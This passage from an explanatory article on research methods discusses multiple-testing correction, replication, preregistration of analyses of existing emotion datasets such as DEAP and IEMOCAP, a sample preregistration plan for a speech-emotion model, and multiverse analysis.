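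Another objection is that correction reduces power, the chance of detecting real effects. One of the paper's reviewers asked why a hypothesis with good theoretical support should become harder to confirm because other people had tested unrelated ideas. Thompson and colleagues replied that a dataset becomes less useful for new discoveries only if researchers correct for earlier tests, and they changed their abstract to make this clear. That is accurate, but researchers who do correct still lose power. With only 32 people, correcting for hundreds of earlier tests would leave only very strong relationships detectable.

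The reviewers also thought it unfair to penalize good researchers for arriving late, especially if earlier teams had wasted the budget on poor ideas or unsuitable methods. They suggested saving some of the budget for later or awarding it on merit. Another suggestion was to give equal shares to the tests within each group of ten. In Thompson and colleagues' version, the first ten tests would each get a threshold of 0.0025 and the next ten would each get 0.00125. This is fairer, but the thresholds still fall, only more slowly, and a single team can ruin the plan by ignoring it.

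A reviewer also proposed giving each team its own random tenth of a large dataset, so that two teams would rarely test exactly the same data. Thompson and colleagues objected that teams would still know the earlier results and could choose their analyses accordingly. The scheme also wouldn't suit a dataset as small as DEAP, where each team would get data from only about three people.

Replication might limit false positives better than correction does. If there is no effect, two independent datasets will both give p below 0.05 in the same direction only about once in 800 attempts. Thompson and colleagues agree that replication would greatly reduce false positives, and Suchak and colleagues say that correction may be unnecessary when a study checks a finding from one dataset in another. According to Aharoni and Rosset, leading genetics journals already require major results to be replicated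 in a second, independent dataset.

Replication allows a much less strict correction but doesn't always replace it. If a team takes the 26 or so false positives expected from 512 tests on DEAP and tries all of them on new people, there is about a 48% chance that at least one will pass again in the same direction. Correcting for the 26 new tests solves this. With another 32 people, a correlation would then have to reach about 0.53, instead of the 0.63 needed when correcting for 512.

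The harder problem is finding a second dataset similar enough to the first. Aharoni and Rosset suggest that geneticists could pool money for a hidden dataset used only for replication. Researchers would explore their own data freely and submit only a short list of candidates to test on the hidden data. Emotion researchers could do the same with new recordings, and the organisers would know how many tests each team had run on them.

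## Can a study be preregistered when the data are already public?

Readers can judge a correction for multiple tests only if they know which tests a team planned and which it added after seeing results. Preregistration lets them check this. Before running an analysis, researchers deposit a plan of their hypotheses, data and methods with a service such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which records the date. They can keep the plan private until they publish, and readers can then compare it with the paper.

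A registered report adds peer review of the question and methods before there are any results. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, as long as the authors keep to the plan. Reviewers check that they did in a second round. This removes much of the incentive to hunt for positive results. Mertens and Krypotos (2019), in *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, note that registered reports contain a higher share of nonsignificant findings than ordinary articles.

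Both practices developed in fields where researchers usually collect new data, so a plan's date can show that it was written before the data were collected. The DEAP and IEMOCAP recordings are years older than any plan written now. Researchers writing such a plan may have had the files for years, and they have almost certainly read papers based on them.

### The strict view and the reply

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues argued in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* (2012) that psychologists almost never commit to a method of analysis before they see the data. They can then adjust the analysis until it gives the result they want, which invalidates the usual reading of a significance test, and readers can hardly ever tell how much they adjusted it. On this view, an analysis is confirmatory, meaning a real test of a hypothesis, only if the researchers registered it before seeing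 the data, and all other analyses are exploratory. Some later writers would reserve the term "preregistration" for plans made before anyone collects the data, which would rule out every study of DEAP.

Weston, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for Increasing the Transparency of Analysis of Preexisting Data Sets*, accept that prior knowledge of a dataset is a problem. Their example is the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey. Anyone who reads the literature on it learns that extraverted participants also tend to be conscientious. A researcher might therefore control for conscientiousness when studying extraversion and health. That is a reasonable decision, but readers of the resulting paper can't tell that it came from the data.

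Weston and colleagues want researchers to declare what they already know about the data and preregister anyway. They point out that preregistration depends on trust even when the data are new. A dishonest researcher can "preregister" a finished study, or file several slightly different plans and later cite the one that worked. They also worry that a strict rule would persuade people who use existing data that open-science practices don't apply to them. Readers should have less confidence in a result the more its authors knew about the data when they designed the analysis.

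The strict view is right that if earlier results on the same people shaped a test, disclosing this doesn't restore the p-value's usual meaning. But a dated plan still shows which choices the authors made before running their own analysis, and most published work on emotion datasets doesn't give readers this information.

### Declaring and limiting what a team knows

Two templates cover existing data. Mertens and Krypotos's template has 10 questions, and the one in *Preregistration of secondary data analysis* (van den Akker, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) has 25. Each of a study's authors gives the dates they downloaded and first opened the files, lists their earlier work with the data, and describes anything they know that is relevant to the hypothesis. They all then state that no other preregistration exists for the same hypotheses and data.

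The templates disagree about how much prior knowledge of a dataset rules out a confirmatory test. Van den Akker and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect knowledge. A researcher who already knows how two variables are related in a dataset shouldn't run a confirmatory test of that relationship there, but one who knows only about a related variable can do so after declaring that knowledge. Mertens and Krypotos are stricter, and regard a study as exploratory if the researchers have already analysed even one relevant variable. Suppose a researcher has calculated how DEAP's participants rated their arousal, but has never compared those ratings with heart rate. The researcher could run a confirmatory test of the link under the first rule but, strictly speaking, not under the second.

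Machine-learning studies are harder to classify. A researcher who has read that the speech network WavLM does well on IEMOCAP has direct knowledge about WavLM, but only indirect knowledge about a new model built on it.

Other safeguards limit what a team can know:

- **Staged access.** In the workflow proposed in *Reducing bias in secondary data analysis*, the organisation that holds the data first releases only part of it. The researcher writes an analysis script using that part and uploads it to a public registry, and then receives the rest. The owners of CASME II could do this through their licence agreement, but only for newcomers.
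- **A plan fixed on one part of the data.** A team can do this on its own. It might develop its analysis on 8 of DEAP's 32 people, register it, and test it on the other 24. For a test with one number per person, a correlation would then have to reach 0.40 to be significant, instead of 0.35. Mertens and Krypotos also suggest developing the script on simulated data, which uses up no participants.
- **A held-back part.** The owner keeps some of the data private until researchers have finished their analysis. Weston and colleagues knew of no major data holder that did this systematically in 2019, although the hidden test sets of emotion challenges work in much the same way.

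Only the held-back part fully satisfies the strict view, because under the other two arrangements the team may still have read papers that used all the data.

### Registering a predictive model

A plan for a significance test can specify nearly everything in advance, but machine-learning researchers expect to try many models before settling on one. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits the registration into two forms.

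Researchers complete the first form before training anything. It covers the research question, what the model will predict and from which inputs, how they will divide and filter the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They may check for missing values beforehand, but not for relationships between inputs and labels. They then train and validate as many models as they like. Before opening the test set, they complete the second form, which records the final model, its settings and random seeds, any changes to the first form, and whether they have already accessed the test data.

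The first form is needed because a team can mislead readers without touching the test set. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. With the same data, the same model is close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will get at least ten shares, because few posts do, but explains only about 35% of the variation in the number of shares. A team that tried both tasks during validation could publish only the first. Emotion researchers face the same choice when they decide whether to predict a valence rating or only whether it is high or low.

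Hofman and colleagues tried the forms with six PhD students, who each built a model that predicted depression in teenagers from survey answers. Each session lasted 90 minutes, including an introduction and a closing interview. Several students had to be reminded to commit to one option. One decided during training that a different way of filling in missing values would be better, but kept to the registered one. All but one saw benefits in the procedure. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test data, for example to try other settings.

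The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers were there to prompt the students, so it can't show how much the forms reduce overfitting. It suggests that filling in the forms doesn't teach people why they should use a test set only once. One student pointed out that it is hard to account for having read earlier research on the same dataset. Many teams using IEMOCAP would have to answer "yes" to the question about access to the test data.

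### The machine-learning workshops

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, after a small trial in computer vision in 2019. The organisers, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, wanted to get negative results into print and to weaken the incentive to beat the best published score (*The pre-registration experiment*, 2020). As is usual for registered reports, authors submitted a hypothesis and an experimental protocol without results, and ran the experiments after reviewers had accepted the proposal.

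The first workshop's results volume, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contains 23 papers. According to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals. Judging by their titles, none of the 33 concerned emotion. In 2021, the second review checked only that authors had made a good-faith attempt at the planned experiments. The organisers summarised earlier positive and negative results in a talk that year, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often plans changed.

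### A sample plan for speech

This invented plan is for a team that wants to show that an extra component improves a WavLM model on IEMOCAP. It fixes in advance the choices that can change a score by several points.

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | All authors have read IEMOCAP results and chose WavLM because of them; one has trained models on the dataset |
| Split | Leave out one session (two speakers) at a time |
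| Labels | Four classes, with "excited" merged into "happy"; all 5,531 turns, scripted and improvised |
| Measure | Unweighted accuracy, averaged over the five sessions |
| Configurations | 12 listed combinations of settings, chosen by cross-validation within the four training sessions |
| Stopping rule | At most 30 training passes; use the number that did best in that cross-validation |
| Seeds | One for tuning; ten for the final models, reporting the average and spread |
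| Baselines | WavLM without the component, with the same 12 configurations and ten seeds; always predicting one class (25%) |
| Smallest gain worth reporting | 2 points over WavLM alone |
| Rule for claiming a gain | The average gain is at least 2 points, and its 95% confidence interval, corrected for overlapping training data, is above zero |
| After the first test score | No new configurations; label any further analysis as exploratory |

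The plan requires 480 training runs for tuning and 100 for the final models. It lists the configurations, as suggested in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), which also allows authors to register a tuning algorithm instead. Giving the baseline the same 12 attempts prevents the team from tuning only its own model. The plan sets a two-point minimum because scores on IEMOCAP can move by about that much when only the seed changes.

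Writing the plan can also show the team, before it trains anything, that it may have too little data to detect a small gain. If the gain varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the corrected confidence interval extends 3.7 points either side of the average, so a true gain of 2 points would probably be inconclusive. The template by van den Akker and colleagues includes a question about this because researchers who use existing data can't recruit more people and need to know what size of effect the sample can detect. This team could look for a larger gain or add datasets. It should also repeat the frozen comparison on a dataset that none of its members has worked with, because they already know so much about IEMOCAP.

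### Do researchers keep to their plans?

*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) describes departures from pre-analysis plans as pervasive. It cites a 2025 survey in which 83% of respondents supported allowing departures if authors disclose them, but respondents disagreed sharply about how large a departure to allow.

The paper proposes a correction for unplanned analyses, which authors may report only because of how they turned out. Suppose a team would mention an unplanned result only if it was at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, and the result is 2.1. The usual one-sided p-value is 0.018. But if there were no effect, 71% of the results that passed the 1.96 threshold would also reach 2.1, so the corrected p-value is 0.71. A result of 4 standard errors would still be convincing, with a corrected p-value of about 0.001. The correction depends on the team saying honestly what it would have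 left out.

Some recent AI papers list their departures from their preregistered plans. None of these papers is about emotion, and researchers who publish such lists are probably more careful than most.

- *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, lists five registered analyses, three of them with departures or problems. The authors stored the plans in their code repository but withheld the identifiers that would prove the dates, to stay anonymous. Reviewers therefore had to take the timing on trust.
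- *IatroBench* (2026) measures what language models leave out of medical answers. Its authors planned a structured evaluation of every response but gave one to only 245 of the 3,600 in the main run. They also counted GPT-5.2's empty answers as harmful omissions, although the plan excluded empty answers. Under the registered rule, five of the six models showed the predicted effect and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08).
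- *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) had registered two error tolerances for an experiment that its authors never ran. They later used one of them as a cut-off elsewhere, and said so.

*IatroBench* shows the benefit of preregistration most clearly, because the plan made it possible to report what the registered rule would have given. Someone still has to compare the plan with the reported analysis, and *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool to help with this.

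It is less clear whether preregistration makes findings more reliable. Registered reports have a higher share of nonsignificant results, as one would expect if it did. But Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers who preregister may already be more careful, so simply comparing preregistered studies with others can't isolate the effect of preregistration.

No affective-computing journal or conference appears to require preregistration, and no count of preregistered emotion-recognition studies seems to exist. Evidence from neighbouring fields suggests that the number is small. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, wrote that NLP researchers rarely discussed the practice. Gundersen, in an undated article, found that none of the top twenty AI journals supported registered reports. Journals that do support them may not accept studies of existing data,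 according to *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology*. NeurIPS invited replications of published claims in 2026, which helps to check old results but doesn't commit anyone to a plan.

### Running every defensible analysis

A team that knows a dataset too well to choose an analysis impartially can run every reasonable analysis and report all the results. This is called multiverse analysis, and it lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on one particular choice.

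On IEMOCAP, a team could report all 72 scores that a model can get under the defensible choices described earlier. There are 12 ways to select and label the turns, and each needs 15 training runs, ten that each leave out one speaker and five that each leave out one session. That makes 180 runs per model for each seed. If the new model beats the old one in 70 of the 72 comparisons, the choice of protocol probably doesn't explain its lead. If it wins in 40, a paper that reported only one of those wins would have been misleading.

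The 72 results all come from the same ten speakers, so they don't count as 72 separate pieces of evidence. Van den Akker and colleagues add that a team can still cherry-pick which analyses to include, and that it is hard to weight each one without bias. They recommend preregistering the list of analyses.

A multiverse also can't remove adaptive overfitting from the model. If researchers have fitted a design to IEMOCAP's speakers over years of published scores, it may look good in all 72 comparisons and still do worse on new speakers. For an effect such as a link between heart rate and arousal, the main danger is choosing among ways to process the data, so a multiverse addresses more of the problem. It also takes far less computing in that case.

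### Objections

Mertens and Krypotos argue that researchers who preregister may still switch to a better method, as long as they disclose that they switched after registering. They are replying to critics who say that a fixed plan forces researchers to carry on with an analysis that turns out to be wrong for the data. Researchers can also register a fallback, such as a second statistical model to use if the first one fails. But Hofman and colleagues point out that a team can follow its registered plan perfectly and still use a poor measure or an unrepresentative dataset.

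The objection that nobody can prove they haven't seen public data is harder to answer. Access records help only when someone controls access, and Weston and colleagues concede that a duty to disclose gives people a reason to stay vague about what they know. They suggest registered reports as harder to game, since reviewers often request changes that would spoil an analysis the authors had secretly run. Another answer is to have different people do the testing. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) proposes this for a software-engineering conference, where one team would publish a reviewed proposal and anyone could submit a report testing it. In emotion research, a group that knows IEMOCAP well could propose a model, and a laboratory with new recordings could test it.

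Others fear that preregistration will discourage exploration. Some of this dispute arises because people use the word for two practices, as *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes. One critic called preregistration burdensome for model building, and *Don't Interfere with my Art* replies that the critic seemed to mean registered reports, which require approval before the work starts. A dated plan needs no approval, and researchers who write one can still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory. Weston and colleagues would go further and leave p-values out of exploratory analyses. For most work on DEAP and IEMOCAP, that would mean presenting a new result as a hypothesis to test on people whose recordings nobody has analysed yet.
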